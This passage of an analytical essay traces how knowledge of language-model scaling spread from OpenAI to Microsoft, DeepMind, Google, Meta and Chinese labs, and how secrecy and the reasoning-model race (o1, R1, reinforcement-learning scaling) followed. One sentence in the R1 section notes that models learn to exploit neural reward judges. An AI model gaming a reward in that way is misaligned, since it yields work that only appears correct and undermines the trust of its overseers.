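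An essay that persuades a company to fund a large training run may have a more lasting effect than an equally persuasive essay against it. A company that decides against a run can reconsider a month later, when a rival releases something impressive, but one that has bought the chips is unlikely to return them, and its rivals may feel that they have to follow. On the other hand, sceptics have an easier task, since a company can wait without anyone's approval. Executives also rarely announce the training runs they decided not to fund, so a delay caused by a sceptic would be hard to detect.

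Sceptical essays also reach people who would use an early warning to prepare. Buchanan's group had to persuade a busy White House before there was proof that scaling would continue. If Sullivan had trusted someone who expected scaling to stall, the export controls might have come later or not at all.

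## What moved slower competitors, 2019 to 2023

Emails, interviews and company histories show why OpenAI's rivals took up scaling. Most did so in two steps. They first let some researchers spend a few million dollars training a language model about the size of GPT-3, and their leaders made such models central to the business only later. GPT-3 encouraged the first step at several companies, and ChatGPT prompted the second at Google, Meta and the large Chinese firms. Microsoft moved before either model existed.

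### Microsoft's alarm in 2019

In January 2018, Microsoft's leaders saw little in OpenAI, though Elon Musk, one of its founders, was telling people that it was on the verge of a breakthrough in AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's report on emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. But both men worried that OpenAI might take its business to Amazon.

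Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. Then Google used the infrastructure from that work to build BERT, a language model that Microsoft struggled to copy. Microsoft had the design, but its machines were inadequate, and training a version with 340 million parameters took about six months. Google already had BERT at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones.

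Scott could see the results in Google's products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points, and Gmail's sentence completion was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the finance chief. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, connects the exchange with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI that year.

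According to *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Nadella and Scott already favoured the investment and Gates was the last holdout. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed Gates an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and more or less answer questions. The demonstration won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead.

OpenAI did not publish Kaplan's scaling laws until seven months after Scott's email, so they cannot have prompted it. Scott had ignored Musk's talk of a breakthrough and became alarmed when his own engineers failed to keep up with a rival whose products were improving. Most of the email is blacked out, and GeekWire points out that the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit were selected to support his case, so someone could have forwarded Scott an article that appears in neither. But the reasons Scott gave were based on Microsoft's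 own measurements.

The investment also came with a supercomputer that had 10,000 of the best training chips then available, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. Microsoft, which had invested out of fear of Google, thus helped produce the model that unsettled Google a year later.

### Cottier's study of nine models

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished for Rethink Priorities in late 2022, provides the fullest evidence for the period after GPT-3. It examines GPT-3 and eight similar models in detail and surveys others more briefly. Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like" model as one that predicts text, uses all of its parameters at once and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine models qualified. Cottier included the other two, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from a group of volunteers, because they looked like failed attempts to build a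 GPT-3-like model.

Cottier drew on the developers' papers, the compute database that Epoch's founders had built, and conversations with people who had trained large models. Most of the figures are best guesses, each with a range that Cottier thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

Cottier judged that the cost of compute held followers back most, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train a model across hundreds of chips. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in compute (with an interval of $5 million to $33 million), and about $49 million including earlier experiments and failed attempts. Jones had allowed $5 million for computation and $10 million for labour. A company trying to match OpenAI in 2020 could therefore have faced a bill more than three times Jones's estimate, though Google could still have easily afforded it. By 2022, Meta could copy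 GPT-3 for about $6 million in compute, mainly because it had newer chips.

In the study's summary, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped followers, sponsored compute second and free software for training large models third. A later section seems to contradict this by putting sponsored compute first, but it is about groups with little money of their own. Publicity could not have replaced the chips these groups needed. EleutherAI, the volunteers behind GPT-NeoX-20B, had wanted to copy GPT-3 from the start. The cloud company CoreWeave let them use its chips for free as a way to test the chips, but there were only enough for a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. French state agencies gave about €3 million of computing time to BLOOM, an open model that hundreds of researchers built together.

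Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the text. Rethink Priorities describes them as "bottlenecked by the insight" of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. Publicity could help supply that insight. So the two rankings apply to different followers, and the one that puts publicity first applies to the companies most able to build dangerous systems. Cottier concluded that drawing attention to information matters as much to its spread as publishing it. That conclusion is close to what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard, and it fits Gwern's claim that rivals lacked conviction.

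### What technical details were worth

Cottier also estimated that OpenAI, by publishing GPT-3's hyperparameters, saved anyone copying the model about 8 per cent of the compute (1 to 20 per cent), worth roughly $440,000. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. EleutherAI could not afford to search for good settings and based its own on GPT-3's, which probably saved about two weeks.

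Cottier thought that releasing GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more experienced engineers. Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software provided much of what the unreleased code would have. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 thought that a high school student with Megatron-LM and enough money could replicate it too.

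If OpenAI's code would have saved Meta's engineers a fortnight, an essay with no code could hardly have saved them more. To do serious harm, the essay would have had to make Meta start sooner, and Meta could have started much sooner. Its copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, was ready in January 2022 after 78 days of work, including 33 days of training, so the project must have begun around October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Waiting for cheaper chips may explain part of this delay, but Hao's account of Meta, discussed below, suggests that much of it came from leaders who weren't interested.

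### How much GPT-3 sped up its rivals

To work out how much difference GPT-3 made, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model of its size. He combined three estimates. Extending the average trend in training compute gave a date about 25 months after the real one. Extending a line near the top of the range, where the largest models lie, gave two months. A researcher who had trained large language models thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier weighted these at 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

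0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 90 per cent interval was 5 to 17 months, which is narrower than the evidence justifies, and Cottier acknowledged that it should probably be wider. The most heavily weighted method, which Cottier considered closest to the right question, gave two months, below the interval. Most of the 11 months comes from the average trend, although the largest model of any year is not average. One of the five trend lines behind that figure put GPT-3's arrival in October 2026. GPT-3 may have arrived only slightly earlier than expected.

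Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered it, partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018 and partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. He made the interval wide because he knew almost nothing about what the two laboratories had been planning.

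Cottier also estimates that someone else would have taken six months to discover the scaling laws, or to build a model as capable as GPT-3, if OpenAI had not published. This repeats the earlier guess, so it adds no support for it.

The timing of a laboratory's own announcement could matter almost as much. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed its paper partly because of concerns about AGI, but that a delay of months "doesn't really count". If GPT-3's whole effect on Google and DeepMind was about six months, a four-month delay is large by comparison.

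### The paper and the demonstrations

OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 paper dull by avoiding hype and discussing the model's weaknesses, and at first this seems to have worked. For six weeks after the paper appeared on 28 May 2020, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their later peak. They climbed steeply after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July.

By then outside developers were using GPT-3 and posting the results. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned the model. They rose from almost none at the start of that period to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most shared and liked tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software, which a manager who would never read a table of test scores could understand at once.

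Slashdot did not cover Jones's post until 28 July, after the peak, so the post cannot have caused the surge. At most, people who were already curious could have learned from it what the demonstrations implied for their budgets.

Outsiders did produce most of the demonstrations, however. OpenAI supplied the model, and users found its most striking uses and posted them on Twitter. They were not writing about scaling, and few of them probably thought they were speeding up a race. Still, anyone who worries about outsiders drawing attention to a powerful technology has a better case against those tweets than against an essay on loss curves. If users had kept their results private, executives at rival companies would have had to get access to the model and find out for themselves what it could do.

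None of this shows what information reached decision-makers at Google and DeepMind. Cottier could not tell whether they had reacted to inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper, the publicity or a mixture, and was "very uncertain" whether the publicity had strongly influenced any leading developer. He also counted everything from tweets to newspaper articles as publicity, and did not separate out commentary on scaling.

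The six months is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how much commentary about GPT-3 could have sped up Google and DeepMind. If commentary accounted for a twentieth of that time, it sped them up by about nine days. Nobody has measured the real share, and it could be zero.

### DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety team, brought the idea of scaling language models to DeepMind when he moved there in October 2019. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for large language models and the benefits of scaling them. Irving told Cottier that work on larger models began shortly after he arrived, because the team wanted to use them in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push".

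DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, using 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3, and kept the model secret for a year. Gwern had counted published models in October 2020, just before the training run began. When Jones observed in the spring of 2021 that no company had announced a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3, DeepMind had already built a better model than GPT-3. Gopher was much less than a hundred times larger, but rivals were moving faster than outsiders could see.

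Irving had learned the case for scaling at OpenAI, so the memo spread OpenAI's knowledge before the paper did. DeepMind's quick start therefore does not show that it would have taken up scaling without OpenAI. Staff moves also created a new competitor in 2021, when a group that included Amodei, Kaplan and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They did not need outside commentary to learn how GPT-3 worked.

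DeepMind's leaders were slower to accept scaling than Irving's team. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his history of the company, that chief executive Demis Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence" (quoted in the LessWrong article *Book review*). As late as December 2021, Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on Gopher, told Fortune (2021) that DeepMind treated language and scale as part of "a broader portfolio of approaches" and did not see either as the only way forward.

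A former DeepMind researcher gives several reasons in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*. DeepMind chose problems it could clearly solve, such as Go and protein folding, and GPT-3 did not solve a problem in that sense. Nobody knew beforehand how much training the model would need to become impressive. DeepMind also valued papers in elite journals, whose reviewers often dismissed work like GPT-3 as "just engineering". And in 2019 it was far from obvious that lowering the loss on internet text would lead to remarkable abilities.

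An essay like Gwern's could address only the last of these obstacles, by giving readers reasons to expect that lowering a model's loss would make it more capable. It could not change the others, such as what DeepMind's scientists got promoted for.

### Google and Meta

By Hao's account, researchers at Google were shocked that OpenAI had overtaken them with the transformer, which Google had invented. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division in an internal presentation to pool its separate projects' computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the proposal until after ChatGPT was released.

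Google trained a model with 137 billion parameters some time before September 2021. By about November, 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, it had also trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was clearly better than GPT-3. Gopher had been trained seven months after the same paper. Turc told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether this would have been a priority. Turc also recalled that Google was very sceptical about using such models even in its own internal products.

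*Large language models as a corporate pissing contest* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes an interview in which Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google until the end of 2020, describes "higher ups" asking, "Why don't we have the biggest model?" Jones had predicted in July 2020 that executives would ask this without an essay to prompt them. Gebru is a severe critic of Google, which forced her out over a paper on the risks of large language models, and she doesn't say in the quotation who asked or when. But as a critic of the race for size, she had no reason to make Jones's prediction look good.

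After GPT-3, Meta's researchers also asked their leaders for the resources to build large language models. Hao reports that the leaders weren't interested and that the researchers scraped together computing power on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and expected it to reach its limits quickly.

Dean's failure counts against the theory that an essay could change a company's direction by helping someone inside it. Dean was one of the most respected engineers at Google, had access to its leaders and its private results, and made the case in person. Meta's researchers could also point to GPT-3. If they could not persuade their superiors, a blog post in support would probably not have made the difference. An essay may have helped with a smaller decision, such as finding the chips for PaLM or OPT-175B, but neither Hao nor Cottier reports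 that anyone used an essay this way.

### China and South Korea

Some Asian companies responded to GPT-3 faster than Meta did. Huawei, the start-up Recurrent AI, Peking University and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory together built PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters. Cottier thinks they finished training it in about October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. Naver, a South Korean internet company, installed a supercomputer the same month and in May 2021 announced HyperClova, with 204 billion parameters. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only some of them at a time, so the two counts are hardly comparable.

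PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but used only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth as much. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that is enough for about 40 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. Even OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget, which favoured large models far too much, would have given at most about 135 billion parameters. PanGu-α's developers may have copied the most famous number in OpenAI's paper, or they may have planned a longer run and had to stop early. Cottier thought they could have run out of time or money or hit a technical problem. PanGu-α was clearly worse than GPT-3, and in 2022 Gwern found the samples from PanGu and Wu Dao generally underwhelming.

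In October 2021 the Chinese server maker Inspur announced Yuan 1.0, which had 245 billion parameters and used slightly more compute than GPT-3. In December the Chinese company Baidu announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters, four years after Baidu published its own learning curves.

*Trends in China's LLMs*, a 2023 survey by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, found a surge in large Chinese models over the previous two years. Leading Chinese laboratories had begun to compete more directly with Western ones by building systems analogous to GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM. The resemblance suggests they were following Western papers and announcements. GPT-3 also made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country, with South Korea second and the United States seventeenth. This is a poor measure of Chinese opinion, because China blocks Google and the few people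 who get around the block are unusual.

Hao reports that Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as an interesting addition to their research and kept their other projects going. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however talented, could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without explaining exactly what it would look like and what it would be good for. Chinese investors put large sums into it only after ChatGPT convinced them they could earn the money back.

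This obstacle was about revenue. A Chinese investor would have learned little from Jones or Gwern about who would pay for such a model.

### The turn after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months the leaders who had held back changed course. Google declared a "code red". The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* recounts that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model, which became Gemini. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which by Gwern's account ended DeepMind's work on Gato, an attempt to train one model for many kinds of task. A few months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg regretted missing the trend and put the company's full resources into catching up.

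Hao concludes from this history that OpenAI's path was not inevitable. She argues that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor was ready to put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did so because of its rich founders, its unusual beliefs and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. On this view, rivals might have waited years without OpenAI. This need not contradict Cottier's six-month estimate, which was for when somebody else would have built a model as good as GPT-3, because Hao is writing about companies that staked their future on such models. DeepMind could have built one by 2021 and still waited years before staking its future on them.

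If Hao is right, the followers were slow enough that a persuasive outsider could have done a great deal of harm. But Jones's and Gwern's arguments had not led the top management of Google or Meta to commit to scaling after more than two years, whereas ChatGPT led them to commit within weeks. That counts against the charge in *Just Pivot to AI* that arguing for scaling before ChatGPT was extremely risky.

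The table rates the evidence that each possible trigger influenced the main decisions. "Strong" means that someone involved in the decision named the trigger. "Moderate" means that a journalist reported it or that the developer's own work points to it. "Weak" means that only the timing or a resemblance suggests it, and "none" means that neither Cottier's study nor the company records contain evidence for it.

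Outside commentary may have had effects that the entries under it do not show. Executives seldom write down which essays they have read, and Cottier's broad category of publicity would have hidden an essay's influence. But the same kinds of record do show the effects of a memo, a failed attempt to copy a model, and a rival's search results, so an essay that mattered as much as any of these would probably appear in them too.

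| Decision | Laboratory paper or published model | Demonstration | Staff move | Rival's product success | Outside commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI, 2019 | Strong: trouble copying BERT | Moderate: enlarged GPT-2 shown to Gates | None | Strong: Google Search and Gmail | None |
| DeepMind trains Gopher, 2020 | Moderate: Gopher's paper credits GPT-3 | Weak: may be part of GPT-3's "push" | Strong: Irving's arrival and memo | None | None |
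| Chinese developers train their first very large models, 2020–21 | Weak: similar sizes and designs | Moderate: Hao links their interest to GPT-3's release to users | None | None | None |
| Google trains PaLM, 2021 | Weak: timing | Moderate: researchers' shock at GPT-3 | None | None | None |
| Meta trains OPT-175B, 2021–22 | Moderate: an explicit copy of GPT-3 | Moderate: researchers ask for resources after GPT-3 | None | None | None |
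| Google reorganises around Gemini, 2022–23 | None | None | None | Strong: ChatGPT | None |
| Meta's leaders commit, 2023 | None | None | None | Moderate: ChatGPT | None |
| Chinese companies and investors commit, 2023 | None | None | None | Moderate: ChatGPT | None |

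## What changes when laboratories stop publishing

The argument that commentary adds little depends on the finding already being public. That was true of the main scaling results in 2020, but since 2023 the leading laboratories have kept much more to themselves. If an outsider works out something unpublished and discusses it, a follower may have no other quick way to learn it.

### How the laboratories closed

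When Cottier surveyed GPT-3 and similar models in 2022, developers almost always published the model's design and training settings but usually withheld the code, the training text and the trained model. He thought they published largely to attract researchers, who like others to check and admire their work. But developers also wanted to stay ahead, protect commercial secrets, prevent misuse and avoid regulators' attention. Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average be more closed in every later year than in 2022.

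OpenAI proved him right within months. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, it disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing both competition and safety. It still reported that its scaling predictions had worked. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems. But the charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a follower could learn that such predictions were possible but not how much compute OpenAI had used.

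OpenAI has not gone back to publishing papers like the one on GPT-3. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), readers have to piece together what they can about its later models from launch posts, web pages and system cards (documents about a model's abilities and risks).

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had also introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. OpenAI had taken the design for GPT-3 from Google's paper on the transformer, and one DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation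 Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

DeepMind still publishes scaling laws, but not the kind a rival most wants. In October 2026, four of its researchers showed in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) that they could predict how well a program would play two video games after training with up to a hundred times more compute. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a sixty-thousandth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher in 2020, and they left language models to other groups. This is what one would expect under the embargo, but DeepMind has long used games in its research, so the embargo may not be the reason.

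Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models in December 2026, also keeps its trained models private. Cottier's forecast has clearly held for OpenAI and appears to have held for Google.

A laboratory that stops publishing can still lose knowledge when its researchers leave. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Most of them probably left for money, shares or a livelier company, but Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, the embargo may have helped competitors gain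 some of the knowledge it was meant to keep from them.

### Restating a finding and inferring one

Gwern and Jones wrote about findings that OpenAI had published. Someone writing today about how OpenAI trains its models has to infer a lot from prices, benchmark scores, hiring or leaks.

Prices are the easiest of these to find. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it cost $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot describes its model as belonging to the three-trillion-parameter class. If an outsider guessed from the matching price that OpenAI's model is about as large, the guess could easily be several times too high or too low, because price also depends on the profit margin, the chips and how many of its parameters the model uses for each token.

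Zeki's hiring figures show DeepMind gaining specialists in robotics and losing them in language models. This is evidence about its plans that no paper provides, though a rival's recruiters probably had it already.

Inferences can also be badly wrong. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate GPT-4's size from the loss shown in OpenAI's own chart, and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training such a model would take nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need nine years to do this, but OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three years after GPT-3. The estimate assumed that code is as hard to predict as ordinary text. Code is usually easier, so a low loss on code made the model look much larger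 than it could have been. A developer trying to catch up with OpenAI who believed the figure would have concluded that it could not train a model like GPT-4.

In the formula H = Σ pᵢ × tᵢ × hᵢ, t, the number of months gained, is usually small when someone restates a published finding. If the finding is secret, the follower has to rediscover it, hire someone who knows it or wait for somebody to publish it, and any of these can take months. A correct inference about a secret finding can therefore save far more time than a good summary of a published one, and so do more harm, but only if the follower believes it.

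Suppose a follower can think of four equally plausible explanations of a rival's new method, one of which is right, and needs a month to test each. Testing them in random order takes two and a half months on average. If an essay persuades the follower to start with a particular explanation, the search takes one month when the essay is right and an average of three when it is wrong. Essays that are right half the time would shorten the average search to two months, saving about two weeks. Essays that are right a quarter of the time are no better than chance and save no time. A large laboratory could test all four explanations at once, so the essay would save it some computing time but hardly any calendar time.

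The follower's own specialists will also be guessing, but they can run experiments. An outsider adds something only by spotting an idea they would have missed or found later.

### From o1 to R1

The best test so far is the spread of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training procedure reinforces whatever earns a reward. It also improved when it worked longer on each question. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

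OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded or how. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the rest from users. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", the user's experience, and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It turned out to be fairly simple. The researchers took a language model that had finished its initial training and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Every solution received a reward r for being correct and for following the required format, and an algorithm called GRPO compared it with the other 15:

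Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 solutions are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an A of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

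After 10,400 steps of this training, an early version called R1-Zero rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Nobody had shown it worked examples of good reasoning. It began writing longer solutions, checking them and starting again when they failed, because solutions of that kind were correct more often. DeepSeek published the learning rate, the batch size and the other settings, and let anyone download the model.

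How much of this did DeepSeek owe to OpenAI's announcement, and how much to outsiders' speculation about it? DeepSeek's own researchers had introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, had also published a paper in August on spending more computation at the time of use, as the web page *o1* (2024) notes. Many laboratories wanted to combine language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of the people who built o1, describes this combination as a "holy grail" for those laboratories.

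Before September, DeepSeek could not have known how well the method would work at scale. OpenAI's announcement showed that results kept improving as it added compute, which is close to Wiener's point about the atomic bomb. DeepSeek would probably have reached the same result anyway, but the announcement very likely raised the project's priority at least a little.

Outside speculation was less useful. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, inferred that OpenAI was having its model generate large numbers of chains of thought and then training on them with reinforcement learning. That was a good guess, but it left open how OpenAI selected the chains. DeepSeek rewarded those that ended in the right result, and deliberately avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning because models learn to exploit such judges. Someone who had read only ARC Prize's guess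 would still have had to find that out by experiment.

Even a perfect guess could have saved DeepSeek only part of the 130 days, because some of them went into work that no essay could shorten, including the training runs. A company with no reinforcement learning programme might have gained more from a correct explanation in October 2024, but the advantage would have lasted only about four months, because by the end of January the company could read DeepSeek's paper.

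Another leak had nothing to do with commentary. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have picked up some of their knowledge this way. It says it did not include these answers on purpose. OpenAI could not stop its customers from posting its models' answers online, even though it could hide o1's reasoning.

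### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

R1 showed that the method worked, but a company planning to spend ten times as much also wanted to know what it would get. Developers were already spending the money. By October 2025, OpenAI had used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI had made a similar jump between two versions of its Grok model. These figures come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who complained that the field was still "more art than science". Their team, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time trying to change that, and fitted the results with this curve:

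R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling R(C) approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain, and B sets how steeply R(C) rises. Suppose a model starts at 25 per cent, its ceiling is 61 per cent and B is 1. At C_mid it solves 43 per cent. Ten times more compute takes it to about 58 per cent, and another ten times to just under 61.

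Kaplan's curves for initial training predicted small but continuing gains, whereas a company on this curve can pay for a hundredfold increase in compute and get almost nothing from the last tenfold. The choice of training recipe therefore matters a great deal, because recipes have different ceilings, and one that looks better in a small test can be worse in a large run. Khatri and colleagues raised their ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers, a fix that the Chinese developer MiniMax had already found and published.

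The Meta team's final recipe combined only existing methods. The team fitted a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. An essayist could not have produced this synthesis, because it required testing each ingredient with thousands of hours of computation. The recipe was much more useful to a developer trying to catch up than any commentary on o1. Meta, which trains large models itself, published it 13 months after OpenAI announced o1.

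Researchers have since published more on scaling reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines how to divide a roughly fixed budget, for example between a larger model and more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of the fitted curves depends on the mix of training problems and on the subject tested. They also compared the strategies a model used before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the model's choice among strategies it could already use. If that holds for larger models, a follower with the full recipe still needs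 a strong model to start from.

By late 2026, an outsider who explains how reinforcement learning scales is again restating published work, after a year or so in which little on the subject was public.

### Whether a result is enough to help a rival

If rivals learned more from o1's scores than from anyone's theory of its training, publishing scores may speed up AI more than publishing such theories. Some researchers concerned about AI risk argue that a hard benchmark speeds up AI more than any clever technique for doing well on it. They think the results of o1 and its successors on difficult public tests persuaded developers who had doubted that longer reasoning was the right direction. An independent test is also more convincing than a company's own because people trust its source more.

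Others reply that nobody can decide what safety measures a model needs without knowing what it can do. How much harm the benchmarks do depends partly on whether the big laboratories have equally good tests of their own. If they do, they learn little about their own models from a public test, although they can still use it to see how a rival's model performs.

The same disagreement has arisen over models that laboratories have built but not released. One proposal would have companies disclose their internal models' scores, let employees talk about how the company uses the models, and give thousands of outside researchers monitored access. Critics answer that this would show competitors which direction to pursue, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the outputs. Defenders of the proposal think competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the main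 ones tend to find out anyway. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union learned about even though it was kept secret from Congress.

If disclosure is voluntary, the companies that agree to it may be the more careful ones, so information would flow from them to the less careful. Requiring every company to disclose would avoid this, but it might also narrow the gaps between laboratories and leave each with less time for safety.

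The o1 case partly supports the critics, because the valuable part was the result, which OpenAI disclosed while withholding the method. But the result was valuable because the direction was new. If a laboratory revealed in 2026 that its unreleased model had gained another ten points from more reinforcement learning, no serious competitor would change its plans. News that a quite different kind of training had started to work could lead several competitors to change their plans within weeks, even without any details. Anyone designing a disclosure rule would do well to treat these two cases differently.

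### The open-weight developers and the remaining lag

Much of what the leading laboratories withhold comes out anyway because some of their rivals choose to publish. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the designs of ten such models from January and February 2026 alone. Cottier had been 70 per cent confident that for the next five years at least one developer, possibly Meta, would stay within a year of the best models and want to share what it had.

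Laboratories that release their models' parameters do so partly for commercial reasons. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that by releasing the parameters, Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines.

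*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first public proprietary model to match an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When their weights were first released, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind (in 2024), R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The gap has therefore varied since GPT-4, but it has not steadily widened as the leaders became more secretive.

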